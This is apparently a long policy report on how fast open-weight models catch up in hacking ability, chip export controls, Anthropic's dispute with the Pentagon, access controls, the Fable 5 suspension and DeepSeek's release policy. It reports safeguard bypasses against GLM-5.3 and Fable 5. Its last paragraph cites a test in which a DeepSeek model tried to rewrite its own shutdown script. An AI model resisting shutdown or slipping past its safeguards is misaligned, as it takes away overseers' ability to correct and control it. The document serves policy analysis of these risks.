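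GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best hosted models of February, a lag of four months. In the network attacks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag appears to have shrunk. Using different tests, CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of a February model, but rated its general ability on a par with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025.

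The other open-weight model in AISI's study, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, lagged by five months on the short tasks. In the network attacks, it did worse than a hosted model that was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because it used only a few networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

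Those models were also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full attempt at one network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which partly makes up for V4-Pro's lower ability when failed attempts have few other consequences.

AISI warned that its figures did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the jump in ability it had seen that April in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. At first, it seemed they might not. Import AI (2026) reported that Moonshot claimed "frontier-level performance" for Kimi K3 on its own tests but conceded that the model trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, they found a much larger gap in exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack).

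The testers used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs from websites. Models earn partial credit for each step toward a complete attack. The most serious result, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable hosted models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 on none. In a 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the hosted models' filters, so they were comparing the models' abilities rather than what a member of the public could get those models to do.

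The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. That is plausible, because a model trained on a stronger model's outputs learns little about tasks that the stronger model's safeguards block. But the reassurance lasted only a few weeks.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company made it solely by training GLM-5.2 further on a larger and more varied set of practice tasks. In Z.ai's own run of CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It did less well on ExploitBench, though its score was more than double GLM-5.2's.

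| Model | Access and date | ExploitBench score | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight, June 2026 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight, July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight, August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | Restricted, April 2026 | 57% | CAISI |
| Mythos 5 | Restricted, June 2026 | 78% | Z.ai |

The testers ran ExploitBench in slightly different ways, and CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 was 21%, so differences of a few points mean little. Even so, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with a model announced in April but was still far behind one from June. When the leading models improve quickly, an open-weight model can be only a few months behind and still be much less capable.

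Anthropic's own tests support that reading. The company concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

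Fasano and colleagues also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in criticising a rival's safeguards, and Z.ai in advertising its model's abilities, but both companies' results put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview in exploit development. CAISI, which sells neither model, published its own assessment in September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

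Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, even after holding them back for about two weeks. Axios reports that selected security partners had access to the model in controlled environments before the release. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and claimed that its models had already found more than 2,400. Two weeks is enough to repair some urgent flaws, but the delay lengthened the time between the two events by only about a tenth.

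Z.ai could have waited longer, but other developers might not have. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, counts at least seven Chinese developers that make highly capable open-weight models. People can download a capability as soon as any one of these developers publishes a model that has it.

### Slowing rivals with chip controls

Chip controls are meant to lengthen the lag. The best recent evidence that chips are scarce in China comes from Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, whose remarks to investors leaked in July 2026. According to Transformer, he said he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a leading model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its customers. Liang thought the shortage would last at least three years.

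A rough calculation suggests that such a shortage could put a developer almost two years behind. Suppose a training run takes three months on 200,000 chips. On 16,000 chips it would take 12.5 times as long, or 37.5 months. The developer could finish sooner by waiting for more efficient methods. If these halve the computing power needed every eight months, the average that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give for 2012 to 2023, then a run started after 16 months would need a quarter as much and take about nine months. The developer would finish in about 25 months, 22 months after a rival that started immediately with 200,000 chips.

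The measured lags are far shorter than that, partly because Chinese developers have other ways to get computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, claimed that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. The publication Transformer considers this almost certain, but it remains an allegation by an official whose government was considering sanctions. Congress was considering one bill to stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power over the internet, and another to make smuggling harder by requiring advanced chips to report their location.

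GLM-5.3 also shows why chip controls that delay the next generation of models may do little to stop a developer from improving a particular capability in the current one. Z.ai improved its model's hacking ability within about two months by training an existing model further, which normally takes much less computing power than training a new one from scratch. Distillation allows similar shortcuts, although Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

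The short lags don't show that the controls have failed, since nobody knows how long the lags would have been without them. Liang's remarks suggest that the controls limit what DeepSeek can train, though an executive speaking to investors has reason to blame a shortage for slow progress. Critics usually object that controls also encourage China to build up its own chip industry. Transformer accepts this but argues that catching up will take years, and that the delay is useful until then. Stricter controls would therefore help most if the dangerous period is fairly short, or if defenders can use the extra time.

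### Weeks, months and years

Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 appeared, but maintainers still had to repair them. If maintainers could repair 500 a week, 10,000 would take 20 weeks, roughly the whole lag between the two models. At 100 a week, 8,000 flaws would still be open when attackers got a comparable model.

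A browser company that can repair a flaw and update most users' machines within six weeks would benefit from a five-month lag between the release of a hosted model and a downloadable equivalent. In that time, it could search its code with the hosted model and send out repairs three times. A two-month lag would still allow one round. The company would benefit again from each better hosted model, provided it got access before attackers could download an equivalent.

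An electricity company may have control equipment that it can't update and expects to keep for 15 years. If it replaces an equal share each year, it would replace less than 3% of the equipment during a five-month lag and only about 12% during the 22-month lag in the chip calculation. Later lags don't give it the rest of the time it needs, because GLM-5.3 remains available to attackers.

Even if the lag is too short for the company to replace its equipment, in a few months it could disconnect the most exposed equipment from the internet, restrict who can reach the rest, and practise running the network by hand. These measures wouldn't remove the flaws, but they would make them harder to exploit and limit the damage from a successful attack. A country that needs years to develop and manufacture a vaccine has fewer quick alternatives, and the lags measured for hacking don't show how long it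 would have.

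## Whether a developer can keep its model from an army

A government can buy access to a model as soon as the developer offers it, without waiting for a rival to match it. If the developer refuses, the government may be able to order it to cooperate, send an intelligence service to steal the weights, or train a model of its own. Unlike a criminal, a government can also declare its use of the model lawful.

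Technical safeguards matter less against armies than against criminals. A developer that sells to an army usually agrees to relax some of them, and an army that has downloaded or stolen the weights can remove them. Most limits on military use come from licences, contracts, law and politics, which work only on governments that have some reason to respect them.

### Licences on released weights

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) had built a military tool called ChatBIT on one of Meta's open-weight Llama models. Some of them worked for the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's main research body. They took a 13-billion-parameter version and trained it further to answer military questions and help process intelligence. They claimed good results, but it wasn't clear whether any unit had used the tool.

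Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the PLA's use unauthorised. It could do little more, because the researchers had no account that Meta could close and an American court could hardly make a Chinese military institute delete a file. Within days Meta announced that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Until then the licence had restricted contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which were willing to obey it, but it had not stopped the PLA's researchers.

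Chinese forces have since had less need of American models. In October 2025 Reuters described about a dozen PLA procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, whose recent models come with a licence that allows almost any use. The notices show what the PLA wanted to buy but not how well it worked. American companies also adapt open-weight models for soldiers. EdgeRunner AI trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites, and reported in 2025 that the resulting model matched GPT-5 on most of the company's own military tests. Evidence from 2026 is thinner. The clearest case in Anthropic's September report is the Malian surveillance system that ran on local models, and it involves an intelligence service rather than an army.

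Local models appeal to armies for practical reasons too. They can run on a ship or in a bunker without an internet connection, and no supplier can read the requests or withdraw the service.

### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

A developer has more bargaining power when an army wants a model it can't download. The best-documented test is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Two lawsuits made much of the record public, and the fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on months of emails between the two sides.

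American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the defence department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were already looser than those for the public, and allowed them to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means letting weapons choose and attack people without a human decision. In February 2026 Claude was the only leading model known to be running on the department's classified networks, according to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*.

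In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". In a memo of 9 January 2026, quoted in AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

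Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

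### The company's case

On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess its expertise in running operations. If a model identified targets correctly 99% of the time, it would make about 50 mistakes in 5,000 decisions, and any of those mistakes could kill civilians. The mistakes might also happen together, because thousands of copies of one model can misread the same unusual scene in the same way.

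The argument about surveillance was that AI allows things that existing law was not written to address. An agency may be allowed to hold or buy many separate records about a person, but until recently it needed staff to read them. At ten minutes a file, reading one file on each of 330 million people would take 55 million hours, or a year's work for 27,500 analysts. If each file contained 10,000 tokens and a model cost $1 per million tokens, the same job would cost about $3.3 million. These illustrative figures show how a search could comply with the law as written but no longer face the practical limit that lawmakers had taken for granted.

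The reliability argument may stop applying as models improve, which an army can check by testing them as it tests other equipment. Anthropic also said that abandoning the limits would contradict its founding values, and better test results wouldn't remove that objection. That is a normal reason for a company to turn down a contract, but a weaker reason to keep supplying a military system while deciding which lawful orders the system may serve.

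### The government's case

The government's best argument is that elected officials should make such decisions, because voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace Anthropic's chief executive. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* adds that a company worried about surveillance law should take its concerns to Congress instead of settling them in a contract dispute.

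Another argument is operational. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty created when the supplier of an essential system reserves control over its lawful uses. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, claimed that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction. A commander with ten minutes to respond to an attack couldn't depend on a company answering the phone. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

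The democratic argument is persuasive about who should have the final say over military operations. It is less persuasive about surveillance, because the department's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress can't debate a programme it hasn't heard of. The argument also doesn't imply that a company must sell its model to the military. Wildeford thought the Pentagon's principle was legitimate but its strategy for enforcing it was terrible.

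### The measures and the courts

On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for departments that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress’ Job* points out that this could have stopped Amazon, which supplies the military, from hosting Claude. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower. According to Amodei (2026) in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, it covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the department.

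The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges to them go to different courts.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's technology | Federal agencies | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic | Everyone who does business with the US military | Lin ruled it unlawful; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
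| Designation under the older, narrower law | Suppliers of national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | The department, and contractors' work for it | In force; an appeals court upheld it and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The older law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no basis for expecting that from a supplier that had stated its terms openly. The government's conduct also counted against it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin stressed that the department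 was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia ruled the other way on the 2018 law, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it doing work the department considered authorised and necessary. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought they made no difference under the law. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic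 refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deceptive, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

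On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse's reason was that the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but the surviving designation doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

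### What a developer can see on a classified network

The lawsuits also showed that a developer has little control over its model once it is on a military system. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, can't block harmful requests as the commercial service can. It has only a monitor that gives each request a risk score. Anthropic can't read the scores, alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask.

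Anthropic's two restrictions were therefore promises by the customer that the company had no technical means of enforcing. If an agency broke one, Anthropic would probably find out only from a contractor, a whistleblower or a journalist. For example, after US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as Maduro's capture. Michael cited the episode as a reason to fear that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

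Michael's original memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later dropped that claim, according to Anthropic's court filing, quoted in Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. The government argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model before delivery, and that the department's testing might miss them.

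That second fear is technically plausible, since a developer decides how to train each version and nobody can fully inspect what a model has learned. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also noted that the department and its contractors test each new version and decide when to install it. The appeals court's majority gave more weight to the department's need for new versions, observing that the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber".

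A developer that restricts the use of its model only by contract has to rely on the customer's honesty. Training the restriction into the model could remove that reliance, at least until someone found a way around it, but the appeals court has let the department treat the possibility of such restrictions as a security risk.

A developer can also refuse to supply its next model. The army keeps the old one, which falls behind as rival models improve. But if open-weight models catch up as quickly in military work as they have in hacking, the army could soon download one as good as the model the developer is still withholding.

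### What rivals accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. Axios had already reported that xAI, which makes the Grok models, had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. Hours after the department broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement.

OpenAI's published terms also allow all lawful purposes. They refer to existing laws and policies on surveillance and on human control of weapons. OpenAI said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safeguards and involve security-cleared staff. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken over his company's customer.

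Limits that repeat existing law do little about uses the law hasn't foreseen, which was Anthropic's concern about surveillance. But a developer that runs its own filters on the service and has staff who can observe it could have more practical control than Anthropic had under its stricter contract. How much more depends on whether the filters can block a military user's request, and outsiders can't check that.

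Anthropic's refusal kept its future models out of much of the department's work, but the department still had access to capable AI, and military use of Claude didn't end immediately. US strikes on Iran began within hours of Hegseth's announcement, and The UnPopulist says Claude was reportedly integral to them. A joint refusal by all the leading American developers would have been harder to get around, but each has a commercial reason to accept the work, and the government has ways to press any that refuse.

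### Compelling a developer to cooperate

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on how far the Act reaches. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) distinguishes between two demands the government might have made: that Anthropic drop terms the department had earlier accepted, and that it modify the model itself to remove its safeguards.

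Dropping the terms would have been simple, since Anthropic couldn't enforce them. In The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow and essential*, the more ambitious demand is that the company train a version of Claude that obeys military orders. Such training needs skilled staff, who may do it badly or resign, and officials would struggle to tell deliberate obstruction from ordinary failure. A government that seized the weights could instead hire its own engineers to retrain them.

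An American company can at least take the government to court. Anthropic won an injunction within three weeks of suing, and its case has produced hundreds of pages of public records. A Chinese developer has much less protection. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and courts there don't overrule the leadership on national security. A Chinese company's terms of use are therefore a poor guide to what the PLA can do with its models.

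### Models that a state trains for itself

A government that trains its own model doesn't have to accept anyone's terms. A leading model costs less than many warships, so a major power could afford one. Chips and experienced engineers are harder to get than money, so export controls may slow a military programme that no licence could restrict. Starting from an open-weight model would save most of the expense.

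Outsiders might notice the data centre from its size and power supply, but a satellite photograph wouldn't show whether it was training a weapons model or a shopping assistant. The state may also have no reason to announce the result. Amodei's worry about a model trained in secret for the Chinese army would apply to any government with enough chips, including the US government.

The remaining limits are the laws that governments accept for themselves. The general law of armed conflict binds every state, whatever weapon it uses. Forces must distinguish civilians from fighters and must not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. States that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether new weapons are legal. The United States hasn't joined, but it conducts its own reviews.

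No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but those talks work by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In December 2024, the General Assembly passed a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to three, but such resolutions aren't binding, and neither is the US-led political declaration on military AI. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite it. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

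### Why software is harder to verify than launchers

A treaty would face a further problem, because states would want to check that their rivals were obeying it. Nuclear arms control has relied on objects that inspectors can count. New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A missile silo takes a long time to build, stays in one place and is visible to satellites. Cheating on a significant scale would have meant hiding large, expensive equipment.

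A drone that needs a person's approval to fire can look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference may be a few lines of software or a single setting. Inspectors could compare a drone's software with an approved version by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. But a match would prove only which software was on that drone at that moment.

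Sampling doesn't help much either. Suppose a state has 10,000 drones and has secretly altered the software on 1% of them. Inspectors who check 50 at random have about a 39% chance of finding at least one altered drone (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). If the state gets a day's notice, it can restore the approved software on all 100 and change it back after the inspectors leave, which it couldn't do with 100 missile silos.

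Inspectors could learn more by examining the model closely or by reading records of who approved each attack. But that access could reveal how to deceive the weapon, so an army would be reluctant to grant it, and the army would keep the records itself. Even software that works as the army says it does doesn't guarantee human control. An operator who approves a target suggested by the model every few seconds satisfies a rule that a person must press the button, and inspectors would find nothing wrong with the drone.

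## What access controls can and cannot do

A developer that hosts a model can refuse to serve someone, whereas rival armies can barely check each other's software. But the developer has to know who the person is, and it can refuse only requests that reach its own servers.

### Checking identities

Before opening an account, a provider may ask for a phone number, a payment card, a company registration or a passport. None of these reveals what the customer plans to do. Someone planning misuse who has a genuine passport and no criminal record will pass, and an honest student without the right documents may fail.

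Identity checks make bans more effective by raising the price of a replacement account. In the earlier calculation, an attacker with a 0.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of a ban on each try needed about 50 accounts. If a throwaway account costs $2, fifty cost $100, which is within the $1,000 budget that RAND's researchers give an amateur. If every account needs a convincing false identity at $200, fifty cost $10,000, the whole budget of a professional working alone. The $2 and $200 prices are invented, and a company that can run thousands of fraudulent accounts could probably afford either.

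A provider also checks only the account holder, who may not be the person making the request. As Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains, people also reach a model through internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents that a business has connected to it. Thousands of employees and clients whom the provider has never checked can use the model through one verified customer's account. A thief with a stolen API key would likewise appear to the provider as the verified customer.

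Identity checks make repeated jailbreaking harder and can help a provider link the accounts used in a distillation campaign. They don't affect anyone who has downloaded or stolen a model's weights.

### Vetted users and staged releases

A developer can also reserve its most dangerous capabilities for people it has vetted. According to SecurityBrief, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Anthropic lifted some of the safeguards on Mythos 5 and gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. OpenAI has said it will use a programme called Daybreak to widen access to its models and loosen their safeguards on hacking.

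Vetting lets a provider judge a request partly by who sends it, which helps when attackers and defenders ask for the same thing. But each approved organisation is another place where an attacker can steal a login or bribe an employee. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of letting an outsider in. With 20 organisations, the chance of at least one intrusion in a year is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. With 1,000, it is above 99.9%. A programme large enough to include most hospitals would almost certainly let some attackers in, though they would get only the model's answers, not a copy of the model, and would lose access once somebody noticed.

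Staged release starts with a few users and adds more over time. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to the law firm Steptoe. While access is narrow, testers can look for faults that few people can exploit, and defenders can repair their own software. If something goes wrong, the developer of a hosted model can return to an earlier stage. This is no longer possible once a developer publishes the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 after a two-week delay.

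Withholding a model's weights altogether prevents tampering and private use, and makes all other controls on users possible. Attackers can still jailbreak the hosted model, steal its weights, build an equivalent, or wait for someone else to publish one.

### The Fable 5 suspension

The US government tried a much blunter control in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 to the public, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, the company could not separate citizens from foreigners among its users, so it disabled both models for everyone while keeping its other models available.

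The government explained little in public. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The company believed the order was based on a report of one technique, which Amazon researchers had reportedly discovered.

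Accounts of what the technique achieved differ. Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. According to Steptoe's summary, Fable 5 also showed in one case how someone could exploit a flaw, which is slightly more worrying.

Katie Moussouris, who had read the research paper, described the method in a post quoted by Willison (2026). The researchers used open-source programs with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. According to Techzine, Moussouris denied that this was a jailbreak.

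Her objection makes sense because finding a flaw is part of repairing it. Suppose a program reserves space for 64 characters of a customer's name but never checks the length, so a longer name spills into neighbouring memory and crashes the program. A programmer fixing this has to find where the check is missing, add it, and then send a long name to both versions to confirm that only the old one crashes. The same long name can also be used as a crude attack on anyone who hasn't yet installed the repair.

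Crashing a program is far easier than taking control of it, and AI models that can do the first often fail at the second. Developers can therefore try to build filters that allow the early steps of an attack, such as causing a crash, and block later ones, such as taking control. However, defenders sometimes need a working attack to prove that a flaw is urgent.

The government had a better case for caution than its silence suggested. Anthropic had called the first Mythos model too dangerous for broad release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports security researcher Peter Girnus's remark that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. If somebody finds a gap in Fable 5's safeguards within days of launch, a short suspension while testers measure the gap may be sensible.

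But that argument supports suspending the model for everyone, and the order applied only to foreigners. An American criminal could have used the same technique. The argument also doesn't explain why comparable models from other companies remained on sale, if Anthropic was right that they could do the same work. Some people in the industry suspected the administration was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

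### What changed when the models returned

Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce. According to Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for flaws in its own safeguards, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. It also worked with the government and Amazon on the new filter against the reported technique.

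According to Anthropic, government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the testers did think this of the earlier safeguards, the technical case for the order looks weak. But the public has only Anthropic's account of their view, which the company gave after reaching a settlement with the testers' department.

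Moussouris, who had asked the government to restore defenders' access, including through Project Glasswing, argued in July that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down. Nobody seems to have measured its effect on those developers, and 18 days is too short to show much. The suspension did take a tool away from defenders, and during that time attackers still had every model they had already downloaded.

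### Whether answering a prompt is an export

US export law was not written with chatbots in mind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is about whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a model a prompt and gets a reply.

The Commerce Department had used a procedure that lets it tell a single company, by private letter, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. It cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but its letter covered foreigners from every country and didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

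Under U.S. export rules, a company can export technology by sending it abroad, or make a "deemed export" by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Giving a foreign engineer the weights of Fable 5 would probably count as a release, but an ordinary user never sees the model's weights, design or code. The Commerce Department has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

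The government's best reply may be that distillation can reproduce part of the model from a chatbot's answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough to make the answers a release under the rules on deemed exports. Those rules exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

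The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory: a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop an item that the rules already cover. Users receive the answers, so nobody would have to argue about whether there was a "release". Restricting individual answers would fit the danger better than banning a whole model, but the provider would have to judge each answer and know the reader's nationality. The Commerce letter named the models and did not include this argument about their answers.

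Other laws fit no better. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June over the Fable 5 order. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the courts may not settle the question until the government tries something similar again.

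### Where export law can act once weights are public

For a published model, the law meets a simpler obstacle. US export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and no licence requirement can retrieve a file from somebody's computer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, nevertheless argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Given how the rules treat files and services, the likeliest ones are:

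- Weights that the developer hasn't published yet. A government can require a licence before anyone passes them to a foreign company or employee.
- Chips, and the machines that make them. Rival developers need both to improve a published model or train its successor.
- Rented computing power. Commerce's view of cloud computing as a service may leave a foreign company free to use American chips remotely, which is what one of the bills before Congress would stop.
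- Unpublished code and technical knowledge, which engineers could otherwise pass on.

Controls at these points would slow rival developers but hardly affect a criminal who runs one copy on a dozen accelerators. American law also can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own weights. China's proposed export ban might do so, depending on how its government defines a tool that can threaten military targets.

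### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

A developer of open-weight models can limit access to a model before releasing it. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on severe risks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company will approve hosted services and downloadable weights separately. People may therefore be able to use a future model on DeepSeek's website but never download it.

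The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. DeepSeek will rate each model separately in the four areas, because a model with middling overall scores can still be unusually good at one dangerous task.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the usual safety assessments |
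| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Analysis against the company's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading hosted models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek won't accept. If a model comes too close to one, the company can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

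Every model considered for publication must also be tested without the filters that protect DeepSeek's hosted service. ChinaTechNews mentions an outside evaluation in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without such filters and 12% with them.

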